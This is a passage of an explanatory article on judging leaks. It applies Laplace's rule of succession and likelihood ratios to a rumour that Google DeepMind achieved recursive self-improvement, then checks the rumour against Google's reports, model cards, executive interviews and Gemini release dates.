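Short records need caution even when they are complete. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next prediction will be right, after *k* successes in *n* attempts, as

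(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule starts by treating every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then gives more weight to rates that fit the results better and takes the average. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three right out of three gives 4/5, or 80%, and ten out of ten gives 11/12, or about 92%.

The rule gives 50% both for someone with no record and for someone who was right five times out of ten, but with no record the 50% only reflects ignorance. In that case, there is a 90% chance that the person's true accuracy lies between 5% and 95%. After five successes in ten, the equivalent range is 27% to 73%.

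Lyra has no documented earlier claims, so the starting probability for Lyra's hint has to come from what people already know about the claim itself. The lack of a record doesn't make the hint 50% likely to be true. If it did, three new accounts could each name a different company as the only one with recursive self-improvement, and the three probabilities would add up to 150%.

If we count only Leo's two missed dates, the formula gives 1/4, or 25%. But Leo has surely made many more claims, and Axios may have had earlier successes in mind when it called the account reliable. The formula also treats every prediction as equally hard, although naming the day of a launch is much harder than naming the model.

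Deletion defeats the formula completely. For the coin-flipper with five surviving successes, it gives 6/7, or about 86%. The correct figure is 50%.

### From a record to a probability

The figures below illustrate how far a hint should change a reader's mind. They are not an estimate of what Google had done.

Suppose a reader thought, before Lyra's post, that there was a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that Google DeepMind had recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. The reader needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the hint is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an account like Lyra's would post such a hint 20% of the time when the claim was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 2.

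Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or about 9.5%. The hint nearly doubles the probability, but the claim is still very probably false. With a ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. The claim becomes more likely true than false only if the ratio exceeds 19.

The starting point matters just as much:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
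|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 34% | 71% |

Two readers can agree about how reliable Lyra is and still disagree about whether the claim is true, because one of them found it more plausible to begin with.

A ratio of 10 is high for a hint. If the account would post the hint 20% of the time when the claim was true, it would have to post it only 2% of the time when the claim was false. It is hard to believe that AI rumours on X are generally that reliable. Axios described users who turned to numerology to guess Astra's release date after an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool. The best reason to trust a particular account more would be a long, complete record in which it rarely announced things that turned out to be false. A few famous successes aren't enough, because readers can't tell from them how often the account raises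 false alarms.

Repeating a claim doesn't justify multiplying by the ratio again. If Lyra and Lentils had separate sources, and each post had a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise to about 17%. If one relied on the other, the probability would stay at about 9.5%, however many people shared the story.

Success with one kind of claim may also add little credibility to another kind. Suppose an account has named ten unreleased models and been right every time. Laplace's rule gives it a 92% chance of being right about the next name. But the account might find names by reverse engineering, or taking finished software apart to see how it works. Axios mentions Tibor Blaho, who shares discoveries made this way. Someone with this skill could find a label containing "RSI" just as easily whether the model came from a self-running loop or an ordinary experiment. For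 a claim that Google had such a loop, the ratio would then be close to 1, and the 5% would hardly change.

A good record on names makes it less likely that the account invents its material, so a reader who worried mainly about invention should raise the ratio somewhat.

Past claims about how companies build their models would raise the ratio more. For example, Axios reported that when OpenAI launched Astra, the company said it was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. A leaker who had posted that detail in July would deserve a higher ratio for a later claim about recursive self-improvement.

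## How the hint compares with what Google and the press reported

The last step in judging a leak is to compare it with independent sources, meaning ones that would have reported the same thing if the leaker had never posted. Xin Zhi Yuan's article about Lyra is not independent. *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* ("Google rumoured to be close to a breakthrough in 'recursive self-improvement'"), published by the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网) on 13 September 2026, probably isn't either. It attributes the claim mainly to industry rumour and notes that Google had not confirmed it.

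Reports from before 11 September show what an outsider could already have known, which helps in judging whether the leaker had inside access. Later reports help to show whether the claim was true.

### What was public before 11 September

Google had published the most important sentence nine days before Lyra's post. In its 2 September launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the company wrote that "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" had helped to speed up both releases. In an agentic loop, an AI system repeatedly takes an action, looks at the result and chooses its next action.

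Google's sentence would also be true of something much more modest than RSI, though it's easy to see why readers took it for RSI. For example, the loops could repeatedly test a model, find the tasks it fails and write new training examples for them, while researchers decide which examples to use. Google didn't say whether the improved model then took over the loop, as RSI in the strong sense would require, or how often people stepped in.

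The company also attributed the improvement partly to demanding training in cybersecurity. It said 3.8 Flash "works harder" too, taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly, which sometimes uses more tokens. So part of the gain came from using more computing power on each answer, which doesn't require a new way of building models.

Xin Zhi Yuan translated Google's sentence fairly the first time, but later replaced "refine" with the Chinese word for "distil". Distillation is a standard method in which one model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate another. The outlet used the altered version to argue that Google had gone further than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had only described AI assisting their researchers. Google's actual wording supports that contrast much less.

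People at Google DeepMind were already using the term RSI in public. According to Xin Zhi Yuan, Yao Shunyu of the laboratory called the release a small step for the model but a giant leap for RSI. Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents there, wrote that this was what it looked like when the RSI flywheel began to compound. On 3 September, the financial site Wallstreetcn described the new Flash models in a headline as a big step towards RSI.

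Google's interest in RSI was public even earlier. In early August, The Information reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's enormous spending. An investment thesis is a bet on the future, so Sekhon was describing Google's hopes. The Information also reported that companies had begun using the term publicly only in the preceding weeks.

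Xin Zhi Yuan summarises the reports about Sergey Brin. Reuters reported in August that Brin wanted Google to catch up with its rivals and was moving resources towards RSI. At a staff meeting in April, he had urged Google DeepMind to go faster. On 9 September, two days before Lyra's post, Business Insider reported that Brin was unhappy with Gemini's progress and was pressing employees to concentrate on RSI. He worked next to Kavukcuoglu in a converted kitchen at Google's headquarters, and had set up a faster way for the Gemini team to get chips outside the usual process.

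Reuters and Business Insider published before Lyra posted, so neither was repeating the hint. But the two reports may not be independent. In Xin Zhi Yuan's summary, each quotes a former employee on how firmly Brin believes in RSI and AGI, and the remarks are similar enough that they could come from the same person.

Both reports also say that Google is pushing towards RSI, not that it has achieved it. Brin's impatience is, if anything, slight evidence against a breakthrough. So is Business Insider's report that Google was recording how some employees wrote code so that it could train Gemini on the recordings. A laboratory whose models could already improve themselves without help would have less need to study its programmers.

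### What the hint added

An outsider could have written Lyra's post from these reports, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of inside access. The post added only the suggestion that Google had finished the work, whereas Sekhon had described a bet and Brin had demanded an effort.

The Business Insider report may have prompted the congratulation to Google DeepMind on the evening of 11 September, since it had put RSI back in the news two days earlier. The word "indeed" also makes the line sound like agreement with somebody else's congratulation, though Xin Zhi Yuan doesn't mention one. The launch post was already nine days old, however, so an insider could have been reacting to an event that outsiders knew nothing about.

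### What Google disclosed in October and November

Google released more details in October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) takes several figures from Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work (the newspaper mentions a level of about 75%) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of code changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

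If both percentages describe the same set of changes, at least 79% combined heavy use of AI with repeated human help. At most 12% were made without such help, and a person may still have chosen the task. This is a good example of RSI in the weak sense, and it covers the months just before Lyra's post.

Observers disagree about how much such figures matter. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A rise from 44% to 91% in five months is very fast for an ordinary tool, but the 88% suggests that Google's engineers still had plenty to do.

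The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much faster the work goes. In an invented example, building a model takes 100 days, including 30 days of writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, those 30 days shrink to 6, but the whole project still takes 76 days because training runs and experiments take as long as before.

Google's safety assessment is more directly relevant to the strong sense. The company defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. One covers automating machine-learning research, and another covers accelerating it. FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a short document describing the model and its tests, lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google would report crossing such a threshold before the end of 2027.

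The result is limited evidence against Lyra. Google evaluated its own model, and the card covers only Argon, so an unreleased system could have been more capable. But if Google already had a self-running loop in early September, it would be a little surprising for its October flagship model to fall short of both levels.

Kavukcuoglu gave the clearest statement. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he said on Google DeepMind's podcast of 19 November that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments. The agents therefore do more than help with code, because they also help decide what the chips run. He acknowledged that the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle in which a system develops one generation after another without people.

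Ten days later, the Financial Times published the interview in which he credited advances in RSI for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. Accounts of the interview differ on how strong the connection was. Radar Digital writes that he attributed the gains to RSI, and The News International that he called it a major factor. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* ("DeepMind head: AI already helps improve itself"), writes only that the gains were related to it. All three report that he wanted to keep some human oversight, but they count as one source because they relay the same interview.

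| Evidence | Period | Subject | Sense of RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code figures in the October safety report | April to September 2026 | How much AI and people each contribute to code changes | Weak |
| Capability levels on the Argon model card | Shortly before the October release | Whether Argon could automate or greatly accelerate research | Closer to strong |
| Kavukcuoglu's podcast interview | November 2026 | Who controls the computing power, and how close a full loop is | Both |
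| Kavukcuoglu's Financial Times interview | "Recent" releases | Why the models improved and came out faster | Weak |

Kavukcuoglu's podcast remarks suggest that he meant RSI in the weak sense when he credited it in the Financial Times interview. If so, the interview is consistent with the October figures, which show people still heavily involved, because AI can speed up a laboratory's work a good deal while people remain involved in most of it.

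Both therefore support the interpretation that Lyra was hinting at Google DeepMind's models doing part of the work on their successors under human direction. The podcast is strong evidence against the interpretation that a largely self-running loop already existed. If the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle in November, it had almost certainly not completed one by 11 September.

Kavukcuoglu might have had reasons to play down the progress, since rival executives were calling for a slowdown and governments were paying attention. But he was also promoting Google's models in a race with OpenAI and Anthropic, and admitting that the full loop was far off made that harder. A secret breakthrough remains possible, but anyone who believes in one now has to assume that the head of the laboratory misled the public about it.

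None of this shows whether Lyra had access. If Lyra had written in September that agents controlled some of the computing power for the next Gemini, the podcast would have been good evidence of access, but Lyra's congratulation contained no such detail to confirm.

### The Gemini 3.9 Flash that didn't arrive

Xin Zhi Yuan's own test was whether a Gemini 3.9 Flash would appear on schedule three weeks later. That meant about 23 September, counting from the release of 3.8 Flash, or 4 October, counting from the article. Google seems to have released no such model by either date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list includes an audio version of Gemini 3.8 on 24 September and an image model on 6 October, but no 3.9 Flash. The list also lacks three of the four Gemini 4 models, so this absence doesn't prove that Google didn't release 3.9 Flash.

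Instead, Google moved on to a new generation, announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The model card is dated 13 October. If the absence of a 3.9 Flash did not fail the test, it is hard to see what would have, though a supporter of the rumour could argue that Gemini 4 passed it by being a bigger advance than a 3.9 Flash would have been.

Lyra's remark about the gaps between Flash releases has some support, because the gaps did shrink. The dates below come from the model cards. Argon isn't a Flash model, but it was the next major Gemini release on the list.

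| Model | Date | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 41 |

Someone looking at these dates on 11 September would have seen a striking acceleration, although the last gap was only three days shorter than the one before. Xin Zhi Yuan argued that people couldn't keep up such a pace, because a normal round of training and evaluation takes at least three months.

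The argument confuses the time it takes to build a model with the time between releases. Four teams that each need twelve weeks and start three weeks apart can release a model every three weeks without anyone working faster. Google may not have organised its work this way, but a three-week gap between releases doesn't imply a three-week development cycle.

There were other reasons to expect faster releases that summer. Pearl noted on 1 September that Brin was reportedly planning to ship more competitive Gemini models quickly. An unnamed engineer told Fortune (2026) in August that Google tends to respond to a failing project by carrying out a huge reorganisation and shifting computing power and priorities. Either could shorten the time between releases, as could the nearly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

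Google again released models quickly in the autumn, launching four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But these look more like versions of the same generation than successive generations. 羅 describes Carbon as the model for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen as the fast one for everyday tasks, and Neon as a compromise between them. Launching them close together doesn't show that Argon built Carbon and Carbon built Neon.

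A laboratory with a self-running loop might also release nothing for months, because it was using its best model internally or because safety tests took longer. So neither the 20 days before 3.8 Flash nor the 41 days before Argon are proof for or against RSI.

Kavukcuoglu's interview lends some support to one of Lyra's points, since he also linked the faster releases to RSI. He could draw on his knowledge of what had happened inside the laboratory, while Lyra's readers had only the dates. His account still leaves the size of the effect unknown. Radar Digital notes that Google did not disclose what share of computing power the agents controlled or how much of the models' improvement came from automated research.

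Even specialists find this hard to measure well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. A release calendar is an even cruder measure. It would be better to compare how long similar research projects take with and without AI agents, given the same number of chips, and check whether the time saved grows with each new model.
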